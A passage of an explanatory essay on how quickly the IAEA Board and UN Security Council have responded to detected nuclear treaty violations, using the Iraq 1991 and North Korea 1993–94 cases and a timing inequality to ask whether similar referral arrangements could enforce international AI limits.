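# How long the UN Security Council takes to act on detected treaty violations, and whether that is fast enough for AI

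## What has to happen between detecting a violation and stopping it?

Arms control treaties often rely on an agency to carry out inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does comparable work under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither agency has police or soldiers. If a state breaks its obligations and refuses to correct this, the strongest step the agency can take is to formally report the state to the United Nations Security Council, which is usually called a referral.

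The Council has the main responsibility for international peace and security. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can order all UN members to cut off trade with a state or freeze its assets, and it can authorise the use of force. A resolution needs votes from nine of the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a substantive one.

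Some proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) copy this arrangement and would have an inspectorate report violators to the Council. No agency appears to have this power over AI today, so evidence of how quickly the arrangement works has to come from older treaties, especially the nuclear one.

### From the inspector to the Council

Nuclear referrals are based on one paragraph of the IAEA Statute, Article XII.C. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the agency and passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith" and "shall report the non-compliance" to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return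 of material and equipment, and the agency can suspend the state's membership rights.

Those penalties look mild because the drafters wrote the article for projects in which the agency itself supplied a state with nuclear help, as the former Australian diplomat Findlay (2015) explains in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*. Withdrawing that help does little to a state that built its programme without it, so any serious pressure has to come from the Council.

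The "inspectors" in the Statute are now a whole department. Analysts in Vienna combine inspection results with satellite images, public information and intelligence from member states. According to Findlay, the deputy head in charge of safeguards (the agency's term for its system of checks) judges whether a case is credible, and the Director General then decides whether to settle it directly with the state or take it to the Board.

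In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, divides the Board's share of the work into a formal finding of non-compliance, a call to remedy it, and a report to the Council. Goldschmidt notes that the Board must report any finding, but the Statute sets no deadline for doing so. Member states have also never agreed on what counts as non-compliance. By Findlay's count, the Director General had reported eight states to the Board for safeguards violations by 2015, and the Board had made findings against six of them: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The other two, South Korea and Egypt, had also failed to declare nuclear material and activities. The Board expressed concern about both but made no finding and sent neither case to the Council.

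A second text governs how the Board decides. Every non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency, based on a template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Paragraph 19 of the template lets the Board report a state without proof of diversion if the agency cannot confirm that all the nuclear material under the agreement has stayed out of weapons. Carlson (2022), drawing on a record of the negotiations, writes in *IAEA safeguards* that the drafters doubted inspectors would ever be able to prove diversion outright, so they allowed the Board to act on strong suspicion that the state had failed to dispel.

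In return, the Board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity to furnish the Board with any necessary reassurance" before acting. According to Carlson, the negotiators wanted to protect states against trivial accusations, though a state that wastes its opportunity also gives the Board another reason to act. The clause does not define "reasonable" in days or weeks, so a government that wants time can offer a partial explanation, then a visit, then more documents. Each offer gives sympathetic Board members a reason to wait.

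Specialists disagree about what "may" means in paragraph 19. Findlay reads the safeguards agreements as giving the Board more room for judgement than the Statute, under which each step follows automatically. Carlson thinks the word only confirms that the Board can report even without proof of diversion, and that once the Board has made a finding, it must report it. The dispute matters less for speed than it might seem, because on either reading the Board decides when to make the finding.

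The template has some provisions for urgent cases. Paragraph 18 allows the Board to call on a state to take essential and urgent action "without delay", even during a formal dispute. Paragraph 22 sends most disputes to arbitration but exempts findings under paragraph 19, so a state cannot delay a finding by demanding a tribunal.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar clause. Its conference of member states brings particularly serious cases to the attention of the General Assembly and the Security Council, and the OPCW's smaller Executive Council can do so directly when a case is also urgent.

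A referral does not oblige the Council to act. Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work, explains in its early 2006 briefing *Iran* that an IAEA report does not put a case on the Council's agenda, because the members still have to decide to discuss it. The briefing adds that the Council can take up a nuclear case that the IAEA has never reported. Findlay describes a scale of increasingly severe responses once the Council takes up a case. The mildest is a presidential statement, which expresses the members' agreed view and imposes nothing. A resolution normally instructs the state to cooperate with inspectors. Further resolutions may add sanctions, and the last resort is military force.

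After the Council imposes sanctions, governments still have to write them into national law, customs officers have to stop the shipments, and banks have to stop the payments. The target then has to run short of something it needs, or decide that the programme is no longer worth continuing.

Libya went through most of this sequence in 2004 but, unusually, had already given up. It disclosed a secret nuclear weapons programme in December 2003. The Director General reported to the Board in February, and in March the Board used a single resolution to make its finding and refer the case to the Council "for information purposes only". On 22 April the Council's president issued a statement welcoming Libya's cooperation. Goldschmidt uses the case to show that a referral need not lead to sanctions. The procedure took about four months from disclosure to statement. Libya had confessed and there was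 no political resistance, but there was also no reason to hurry.

### Five dates and one test

Most cases are messier than Libya's, and the Statute's automatic wording is a poor guide to how they unfold. Five dates make them comparable:

1. the day on which inspectors first hold evidence of a violation;
2. the day on which the agency's governing body makes a formal finding;
3. the day on which it refers the case to the Security Council;
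4. the day on which the Council adopts its first resolution on the case;
5. the day on which the Council first imposes binding sanctions.

The first date is the least certain, because evidence tends to arrive as an anomaly in a laboratory result or a gap in the accounts, and people may argue for months about whether it means anything. A presidential statement does not set the fourth date, because it orders nothing. The fifth date is separate from the fourth because a first resolution often contains only demands.

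These dates cover the middle of the story. A violation begins before inspectors notice it, and sanctions start to hurt some time after the Council votes for them. Putting both ends back gives the condition that a referral system has to meet if it is to prevent a violator from reaching its goal:

*detection lag + time to a finding + time to referral + time to a Council decision + time for the measure to bite < breakout time*

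Detection lag is the time between the start of the violation and the first evidence of it. The four middle terms make up the response time, which runs from the first evidence to a measure that constrains the violator. Breakout is a state's move from permitted or concealed activity to the capability that the agreement exists to prevent, and breakout time is how long that move takes.

Some terms can be zero. The Board can make its finding and its referral on the same afternoon, as it did with Libya, and the Council can act without a referral. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the violation will stop, since a government may feel the sanctions in time and carry on regardless. But we can use the inequality to identify arrangements that are bound to be too late, however committed everyone is.

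### Where the time limit comes from

The idea dates from the start of nuclear arms control. In March 1946 a committee led by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, gave the US government a plan for the international control of atomic energy. The consultants, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did not believe inspection alone would work. The same plants can make material for power stations and bombs, so an inspector in a nationally run plant would have to prove what its owner intended.

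Their plan, later known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, would have given the mines and the dangerous plants to an international authority. Any government that ran such a plant itself would then be in breach, whatever reason it gave. The consultants wanted the breach to warn other nations early enough for them to act, alone or together. This requirement is the inequality in words, and the plan addressed both sides of it by making a violation easy to recognise and ensuring that it would begin a long way from a bomb.

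Governments did not adopt the plan. Under the NPT, states own their plants and inspectors visit them, which brings back the problem of what to do when inspectors find something ambiguous.

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the best-known account of that problem. He first made the argument in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, titled *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), and then in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection – What?". Public debate at the time was about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé argued that detection alone does not deter violations. A government considering a violation asks what will happen once others find out, and it will go ahead if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

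*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reviews the reactions to a violation that Iklé considered. Iklé had little faith in world opinion, because the public forgets. He thought economic and political sanctions could be useful, mostly against cautious violators, but expected the injured countries to tire of them when they had other interests to pursue. He thought military measures that only restored the balance from before the treaty would deter little, because a violator who might escape detection, and who at worst ends up where he started, has little to lose. Iklé put more hope in measures that left the violator worse off than before, but warned that the countries imposing them would have to make real sacrifices by spending more on their militaries and risking a faster arms race.

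Roberts writes that Iklé hardly anticipated the part the Security Council would later play. By 2001, its members had accepted the role of last resort under the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties.

Iklé's argument also shows a limit of the timing test. He was writing about deterrence, and a late punishment can still deter if governments believe it will come and will hurt. A response that misses the breakout deadline might therefore still discourage the next violator. But a state that has completed a bomb can threaten those who want to penalise it, so it is far better able to discourage or absorb their reaction. The later the response, the more it depends on outsiders' willingness to confront a stronger opponent, which Iklé doubted.

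Under paragraph 28 of the IAEA's template agreement, the purpose of safeguards is the "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and the deterrence of diversion by the risk of early detection. The agreement does not define "timely". An advisory group of technical experts spent several years on the question and proposed figures in 1977 (Cochran, 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The IAEA accepted the figures as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

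The experts started from conversion time, the time a state needs to turn nuclear material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent of the fissile isotope uranium-235) need the least work and are called direct-use materials. If they are still inside spent reactor fuel, which is intensely radioactive, the state must first extract them chemically. Ordinary unused reactor fuel contains low-enriched uranium, which the state must enrich further. The table combines the conversion times in the 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* with the timeliness goals that Cochran quotes from an earlier edition.

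| Material at the start | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals apply to a significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, for example, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency can accept longer detection times in a state where it has concluded that no undeclared nuclear activity exists.

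In every row the goal is at least as long as the slowest conversion time, so an agency that only just met its goal would discover the diversion when the bomb parts were already finished. That would leave no time for the Board, the Council or sanctions to stop it. For metal the goal is three to four times the conversion time. Cochran found this puzzling, and thought that even detection within seven to ten days would leave too little time for the staff to write their report and the Board to pass it on. He also checked the conversion estimate against the Hiroshima bomb. In 1945 Los Alamos apparently made its last uranium parts within nine days of receiving the metal.

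In the IAEA's defense, its goals are outer limits, and an inspector may arrive the week after a diversion. Conversion times are also worst-case estimates, for a state that has already built its secret workshops, rehearsed with dummy material and tested all the non-nuclear parts. Few states would be so well prepared. But Cochran noted in 2005 that the agency inspected less often than its own goals implied, because it lacked money and member states resisted more visits.

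### Breakout time needs a start and an end

Published estimates of breakout time can differ by a factor of twenty because they start counting at different points. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of a small, hastily built plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The plant could be running four to six months after construction began, and about a week later would have produced its first 10 kilograms of plutonium, roughly two bombs' worth. Breakout takes up to half a year if measured from the start of construction, but only about a week if measured from the plant's startup.

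The end point is just as open. One analyst might stop the clock when the state has enough material for a bomb, another when it has an assembled device or a warhead that fits on a missile. The IAEA's conversion time stops at finished metal parts and leaves out both the transport of the material beforehand and the assembly of the bomb afterwards. A figure quoted without its two end points cannot go into the inequality at all. (An AI limit would need its own pair, perhaps the start of a forbidden training run and the moment when copies of the finished model are beyond recall.)

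Both sides of the inequality also have to be measured from the same starting point. If a state expels inspectors and openly converts its declared stocks, the detection lag is close to zero. If it removes material in secret, breakout time runs from the removal, so each day before discovery leaves one less day to respond.

Suppose that a state secretly removes spent fuel containing 8 kilograms of plutonium. At the slow end of the IAEA's range, the breakout takes 90 days from the removal to finished metal parts. The other figures are fairly generous assumptions. Inspectors notice after 30 days, a third of the time that the detection goal allows. Within another 14 days, the Director General reports and the Board makes its finding in a special session, whereas waiting for the next regular meeting could take up to three months. The referral goes out a day later. The Council agrees on binding sanctions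 in 30 days, and they start to have an effect 60 days after that. The total is 30 + 14 + 1 + 30 + 60 = 135 days, so the sanctions start to have an effect 45 days after the parts are finished.

If the state were converting low-enriched uranium at the slowest rate, which takes about 365 days, the same 135 days would leave 230 to spare. If inspectors took the full year that the goal allows for this material, the total would rise to 470 days and the response would again come too late. With plutonium metal, the state would have its parts by the tenth day, almost three weeks before inspectors noticed the loss.

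In the spent-fuel case, even if the Council voted on the day the referral arrived, the whole process would take 105 days, which is longer than the 90 available. Detection takes 30 days and the sanctions take another 60 to have an effect, so those two steps alone use up the 90 days.

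## Why did the Council act on Iraq within weeks in 1991?

Iraq was the first state that the IAEA's Board found in noncompliance, and the first that it referred to the Security Council. The Council adopted a resolution on the case 28 days after the Board's finding of 18 July 1991, close to the 30 days assumed for that step in the spent-fuel example above. But few later violators would be in Iraq's position. Iraq had just lost a war, sanctions had been in force for almost a year, and the inspectors were working for the Council.

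### Years of inspections that missed the programme

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear site, the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, twice a year. Thorne (1992), who led one of the later inspections, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the areas under safeguards covered little more than a quarter of the site. For years the press had speculated about secret work, but the agency had no firm information.

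Iraq was meanwhile building a large industry to enrich uranium, mainly with calutrons. These machines send a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field, where heavier ions follow a wider curve than lighter ones, so the isotopes land in separate collectors. Inspectors later found a plant at Tarmiya that they estimated had cost several billion dollars. According to the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991), the plant had a power supply of more than 100 megawatts and room for about a hundred separation units. Iraq was planning a duplicate plant elsewhere, and it held nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

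Iraq even did some of the secret work in a facility under safeguards, where it irradiated undeclared uranium and produced about three grams of plutonium. When this came out, Iraq called the amount insignificant. The German governor replied, according to the IAEA's record of the Board's September 1991 debate, that the agency might have exempted so small a quantity if Iraq had reported it.

Detection therefore took years, and it did not come from ordinary safeguards. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The Council responded the same day and imposed broad sanctions on 6 August. In early 1991 a US-led coalition bombed Tuwaitha and drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Inspectors got the power to look for what they had missed only after the war.

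### From the ceasefire to Resolution 707

The Council set its ceasefire terms on 3 April 1991 in *Resolution 687*, which gave Iraq 15 days to declare all its nuclear-weapons material and equipment. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, was to begin inspections immediately. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would deal with chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and could also choose extra sites for the nuclear inspectors. The Council cited "reports in the hands of Member States" that Iraq had tried to acquire material for nuclear weapons, and did not wait for the IAEA to prove a violation.

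Iraq accepted the terms on 6 April and said on 18 April that it had nothing to declare. After a query from the IAEA, it declared some nuclear material and facilities on 27 April. The first inspectors arrived on 14 May. At Tuwaitha they found stripped buildings, some of which the Iraqis seemed to have wrecked further after the bombing to hide their use. They visited Tarmiya on 20 May and found a power supply far too large for the transformer factory Iraq claimed to have there.

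These were still only oddities. David Kay, who led most of the second inspection, later said that the first team's report would have been a routine one to the effect that the Iraqis had nothing. Findlay writes that the agency never issued the report because the second inspection overtook it.

The Council was able to act within weeks mainly because governments supplied intelligence. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha as soon as the first inspection team had left, and veterans of the American wartime calutron programme studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya. The discs turned out to be calutron magnets. A second team arrived on 22 June to look for them. Iraqi officials kept the team out of a barracks at Abu Ghraib on 23 and 25 June, and by the time they opened the site on 26 June, the equipment was gone.

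On 28 June the team arrived unannounced at a military camp in Falluja. While guards blocked the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two colleagues chased it by car and found nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment. They took detailed photographs, although Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to stop them.

The Council met on the evening of 26 June, the same day it received letters about Abu Ghraib from Blix and UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus. According to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991), the French representative complained that inspectors had lost four days, in which Iraq could have removed the traces. Iraq's representative said the delay was one day and blamed a religious holiday.

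The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1991), issued on the day of the shooting at Falluja, condemned Iraq's conduct and announced that Blix, Ekéus and the UN's head of disarmament would leave for Baghdad that evening. On 7 July Iraq admitted to a large secret enrichment programme. The Board made its finding 11 days later.

Resolution 687 is dated 3 April, though Findlay gives 8 April. The Board voted on 18 July, according to Blix's letter to the UN, in the United Nations' *Nota del Secretario General* (1991), and the chronology in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). Findlay dates the decision to 15 July, possibly because the UN sent the Council the report on the first two inspections that day. Findlay also gives 31 votes in favour, while Blix's letter gives 29.

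On 15 August 1991 the Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 707*. It demanded full disclosure and unrestricted access for inspectors, and ordered Iraq to stop all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry.

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Council imposes sanctions over Kuwait | 6 August 1990 | – |
| Council creates the inspections (Resolution 687) | 3 April 1991 | 240 |
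| First inspection begins | 14 May 1991 | 41 |
| Inspectors photograph the convoy | 28 June 1991 | 45 |
| Board makes its finding and decides to refer the case | 18 July 1991 | 20 |
| Council adopts Resolution 707 | 15 August 1991 | 28 |

The Council adopted Resolution 707 on 15 August, 48 days after inspectors took the photographs at Falluja and 87 days after they first saw an anomaly, at Tarmiya on 20 May.

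Iraq came under sanctions 346 days before the Board made its finding, although sanctions would normally come last, after the evidence, the finding, the referral and a first resolution. The Council's first resolution on the weapons also came before the inspectors' evidence. When Blix sent the referral to New York, the day after the Board's vote, the Council had been dealing with Iraq's nuclear programme for three and a half months and had already condemned Iraq in public. The 28 days are therefore a measure of how quickly the Council could take the next step in an existing case, and give little evidence of how quickly it would take up a new one.

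### What made the Council fast

Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War probably mattered most. Canada's governor told the Board in September that the consensus in the Council came essentially from Iraq's role as the aggressor in that war. The governor added that the defeat had given the Council more authority to enforce its demands, which it might not have with a future violator. Iraq also had reason to fear another attack, since the formal ceasefire depended on its acceptance of Resolution 687. At the 26 June meeting, Iraq's representative asked whether the complaints were meant to prepare world opinion for another attack.

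The Council also had no need to negotiate sanctions, because they were already in place. Under Resolution 687, the ban on Iraqi exports would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so governments that sympathised with Iraq could not lift the ban without the agreement of the other permanent members.

The Council did not have to wait for the Board because it received reports directly. In 1991 the Council gave the task to Blix rather than to the agency. Findlay explains that it hoped to bypass the Board, where Iraq had a seat. Blix sent the inspectors' raw reports to the Council through the UN Secretary-General. UNSCOM received copies, sometimes before the IAEA's offices in Vienna had opened for the day. In August UNSCOM's deputy head, Robert Gallucci, told the Council about the secret plutonium without waiting for Blix's approval.

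IAEA inspectors also tended to give the state a chance to fix a problem before reporting it, while UNSCOM reported every problem it met. One government told the IAEA's Iraq team that the team's job was to tell the Council about the problem, not to solve it.

Finally, no permanent member wanted to protect Iraq. All five jointly submitted the draft of the IAEA Board's resolution. The Soviet governor later told the Board that this text had formed the basis for part of Resolution 707, so the five countries that could have vetoed Resolution 707 had already agreed on some of its substance in Vienna. Even Cuba, which had voted against Resolution 687 in April and abstained in the Board's July vote, voted for Resolution 707.

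The Council still acted quickly five and six years after the war, when much of the urgency had gone, so the mood just after the war probably doesn't fully explain its speed in 1991. Iraq refused inspectors access to sites on 11 and 12 June 1996, and the Council demanded access in a unanimous Chapter VII resolution on the afternoon of 12 June (United Nations, 1996). A year later, UNSCOM's chairman told the Council of new refusals on the day of the second incident, and the Council had a draft resolution before it nine days later (United Nations, 1997). Direct reporting to the Council is a likely reason for this speed, but the sanctions and the inspectors' mandate were also still in place, and we can't tell from these two episodes how much each contributed.

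The Council's quick resolutions did not make Iraq comply quickly. Iraq refused access again on 13 June 1996, one day after the Council's demand, according to the UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (1996).

Iraq had behaved in much the same way after Resolution 707. In September 1991 it blocked a team that planned to use helicopters. Later that month it held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand over documents about the weapons programme. The chronology in the UN's *UNSCOM* records that Iraq released the team after the Council's president threatened enforcement. The Council did not consider Iraq to have accepted Resolution 707 unconditionally until 24 September, 40 days after adopting it.

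Even with the advantages the Council had in Iraq, inspectors did not begin destroying the enrichment equipment until a visit that started on 11 October, 105 days after the chase at Falluja gave them solid evidence. Iraq could do little enrichment in the meantime, but only because the war had already halted the work.

### An invasion ahead of the evidence

IAEA inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. The nuclear part of the case had been nearly settled. Findlay writes that in 1997 Blix informally suggested to Council members that they could declare the nuclear goals of Resolution 687 met. But the United States did not want to strengthen the case for lifting sanctions, and UNSCOM still had open questions about Iraq's other weapons.

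On 8 November 2002 the Council adopted Resolution 1441, which brought back inspections and required Iraq to give a full account of its weapons programmes. The Council warned that false statements and a failure to cooperate would be a "material breach", a phrase it had also used in Resolution 707. IAEA inspectors returned that month alongside UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, which Blix now headed.

Neither body ever reported a material breach. When a television interviewer asked Blix how much obstruction would justify such a report, he said that one flat tyre on an Iraqi escort car was an accident but two or three on the same trip might be serious, and he put the line "somewhere between one and two."

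In March 2003, about four months after the resolution, a US-led coalition invaded Iraq. The governments behind the invasion claimed that Iraq still had banned weapons programmes, and the inspectors had to leave before they finished checking. The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team, then searched the country for the weapons without success.

Governments had supplied intelligence in 1991 too, but inspectors checked it on the ground, and Iraq confessed nine days after they photographed the convoy. In 2003 the coalition went to war on claims that inspectors had not confirmed and that turned out to be wrong. Giving a state a "reasonable opportunity" to explain itself can slow the Board down, but it also gives inspectors time to catch such mistakes.

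The invasion also left the IAEA knowing less about what was happening in Iraq. The coalition refused to let the agency's inspectors back in, apart from one operation in June 2003 to secure nuclear and radiological material. As order broke down, people smuggled equipment and materials out of the country, and the states that imported them did not tell the agency.

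## How did North Korea reach a nuclear test while its case was before the Council?

North Korea's case followed the procedure in the IAEA Statute more closely than Iraq's did. Inspectors found the first discrepancies, the Board made a finding, and the case went to the Council. There had been no recent war with North Korea, and the Council had no sanctions in force against it. The Board reported North Korea to the Council in April 1993, June 1994 and February 2003. The Council imposed its first sanctions on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

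### Samples that contradicted the declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and had 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. It took more than six years, until 10 April 1992. The Board urged it to hurry in September 1991, but Findlay notes that the NPT itself has no procedure for dealing with a breach.

Since 1986, North Korea had been running a small reactor at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes this type of reactor as ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium. The Yongbyon reactor could produce enough for about one bomb a year.

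On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material and plants. The list included a nearly finished "Radiochemical Laboratory", which was really a reprocessing plant, a place for chemically separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea said it had used the plant once, in 1990, to separate about 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods. (Findlay writes that the declaration left out the plant, but Blix, who visited it that month, told the Council that North Korea had listed it.)

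Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where operators handle plutonium. According to Albright, the results contradicted the declaration in several ways. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium, so the amount of americium in a sample indicates how long ago the plutonium was separated. The wipes suggested that operators had separated plutonium on different occasions in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mix of plutonium isotopes in the waste also differed from the mix in the declared plutonium, which suggested that the two had come from different fuel. In a briefing to the Council published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the waste and the plutonium to two gloves from different pairs, each missing its partner.

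The analysts could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. If North Korea had reprocessed extra fuel from an old research reactor, the amount was at most a few tens of grams. If it had secretly unloaded the Yongbyon reactor, it could have several kilograms. Albright thought North Korea might already have 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

Examining the waste could settle the question. Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. American satellite pictures showed two likely waste sites at Yongbyon. North Korea had covered one with earth and trees. The other was a building with its lower storey hidden by landscaping. Two IAEA officials had visited the building in September 1992, before the agency received the pictures, and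 had seen only one storey.

The discrepancies appeared in the summer of 1992, but the agency did not formally demand access to the two sites until 9 February 1993. It first tried to get in without a confrontation. Blix asked for an informal "visit", raised the matter with North Korea's atomic energy minister in Vienna, and sent a mission to Pyongyang in January. The February demand was for a special inspection, which the agency had never before requested at an undeclared site. North Korea replied that both sites were military.

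The Board met behind closed doors in late February and looked at the satellite pictures, the first American intelligence it had seen. On 25 February it endorsed the demand and asked Blix to report back within a month. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, reports that the Board gave North Korea three months, but Albright also reports a deadline in March. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, which requires three months' notice.

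The Board made its finding and referred the case to the Council on 1 April, 51 days after the demand for a special inspection. The vote was 28 to 2, with China and Libya against and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstaining.

### Forty days to a resolution

Blix briefed the UN Security Council on 6 April. Two days later, the Council responded with a statement that its president made to the media. In it, the members said they were "concerned at the situation which has arisen" and encouraged the IAEA to continue its consultations, but they did not mention noncompliance. Fischer points out that in January 1992 the Council had promised "appropriate measures" if the IAEA notified it of any violation.

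On 11 May, 40 days after the finding, the Council adopted *Resolution 825* (1993) by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. According to Findlay, the members were deeply divided. China opposed a demand that North Korea return to compliance, so the Council only "called upon" North Korea to do so. The Council set no deadline, threatened no penalty, and asked Blix to report "in due time".

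China was one of only two members out of 34 to vote against the finding in Vienna, and the finding passed anyway. In the Security Council, however, China had a veto, so the other members had to write a resolution that it would at least let pass. The Council took 40 days to act on North Korea, compared with 28 days on Iraq in 1991. The larger difference was that Resolution 707 had ordered Iraq to stop nearly all nuclear activity.

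North Korea used the Council's involvement as a reason to limit its cooperation with the IAEA. According to Blix's report in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), on 1 May the North Korean minister called the draft resolution a "great obstacle" to talks with the agency. That month inspectors could do little more than service their cameras and seals, and in August they could complete only part of their work. When an IAEA team went to Pyongyang in September, the North Koreans wanted the agency to cancel its resolutions and discipline the staff responsible.

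Talks with the United States had more effect. On 11 June, the Americans persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal from the NPT, a day before it was due to take effect. In March 1994 North Korea again blocked inspectors at the reprocessing plant, and the Council issued another statement. North Korea later allowed some of the blocked work as "a special exception", citing progress in its talks with the Americans.

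### Three weeks at the Yongbyon reactor

The fuel in the reactor was the best remaining evidence of what North Korea had done. North Korea said that almost all of it was the original load from 1986. If the operators had secretly removed fuel to extract plutonium, the replacement rods would have spent less time in the reactor, and measurements could reveal this. To check, inspectors needed to measure a few hundred rods from known positions. They had explained this to North Korea in February 1993, expecting it to unload the reactor that spring, but North Korea then postponed the work.

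On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the IAEA that it had started unloading fuel rods from the reactor. It had said the job would take two months, and some American and IAEA officials expected it to take longer. But Albright reports that the operators had a new, faster machine that Western intelligence did not know about, and that they worked around the clock. They let inspectors watch but not select any rods. North Korea offered to allow measurements later, when the rods were in the storage pond. The IAEA refused, because by then nobody would be able to tell which part of the reactor each rod had come from.

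Talks in Pyongyang broke down on 27 May. The same day, Blix warned the UN that almost half the fuel was out of the reactor and that the chance to select the right rods would be gone "within days", the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994). A European diplomat told the paper that the agency had about five days.

The Council met for five minutes on the evening of 30 May, from 9.15 to 9.20 (*3383rd Meeting*, 1994). The president read a statement that "strongly urges" North Korea to unload the fuel in a way that keeps the measurements possible. The agency then offered three ways of doing this, and North Korea accepted none.

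On 2 June Blix reported that the opportunity was lost. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) calls the result irreversible. North Korea had destroyed the evidence within three weeks of announcing the unloading and within six days of Blix's warning.

The Council responded to the warning in only three days, so it could hardly have met much sooner. But its members had not agreed on any penalty for North Korea to fear. The case had been before them for more than 13 months when North Korea began unloading fuel from the reactor, and everyone involved had known for most of that time that the reactor would need refuelling.

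The unloading destroyed evidence about the past, but the fuel remained in the pond, where inspectors were watching it. Albright estimated that the fuel contained 25 kilograms of plutonium, give or take 8, enough for four or five bombs if North Korea separated it.

### A freeze negotiated outside the Council

On 3 June the United States broke off its talks with North Korea and began to seek sanctions. China and Japan opposed them, so the United States switched to a plan for gradual sanctions, but still expected a vote to be weeks away. On 10 June the IAEA Board found that North Korea was widening its noncompliance, reported it to the Council again and cut off most technical aid, worth about $250,000 a year. North Korea left the IAEA three days later. It also repeated its warning that sanctions would mean war.

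Former US President Jimmy Carter then travelled to Pyongyang and met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung. On 22 June President Clinton announced that North Korea would freeze its nuclear programme and that the United States would stop pushing for sanctions.

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze, and eventually dismantle, the Yongbyon reactor, the reprocessing plant, the fuel factory and two larger reactors it was building. In return, the United States would supply fuel oil and arrange for an international group to build two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, at a cost of about $4 billion. The Council contributed by asking the IAEA, on 4 November, to monitor the freeze.

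The agreement left the original dispute unresolved. Fischer estimated that the IAEA would have to wait at least five to seven years to see the two waste sites. The Hoover Institution published a similar criticism, adding that North Korea did not have to dismantle anything until both new reactors were complete.

The freeze nevertheless stopped a much larger programme. Fischer writes that North Korea was due to finish the first of the two larger reactors in 1995 and it could have produced 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* says both reactors and a second reprocessing line could have allowed North Korea to make up to 30 bombs a year. It argues that no punishment for past violations, short of war, could have stopped that construction.

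North Korea agreed to the freeze 19 days after the United States began seeking sanctions. But the Council had not voted on any, and the freeze came only when direct talks resumed. The timing is therefore not enough to show whether North Korea was responding to the threat of sanctions or the offer of a deal.

### A new referral and no statement

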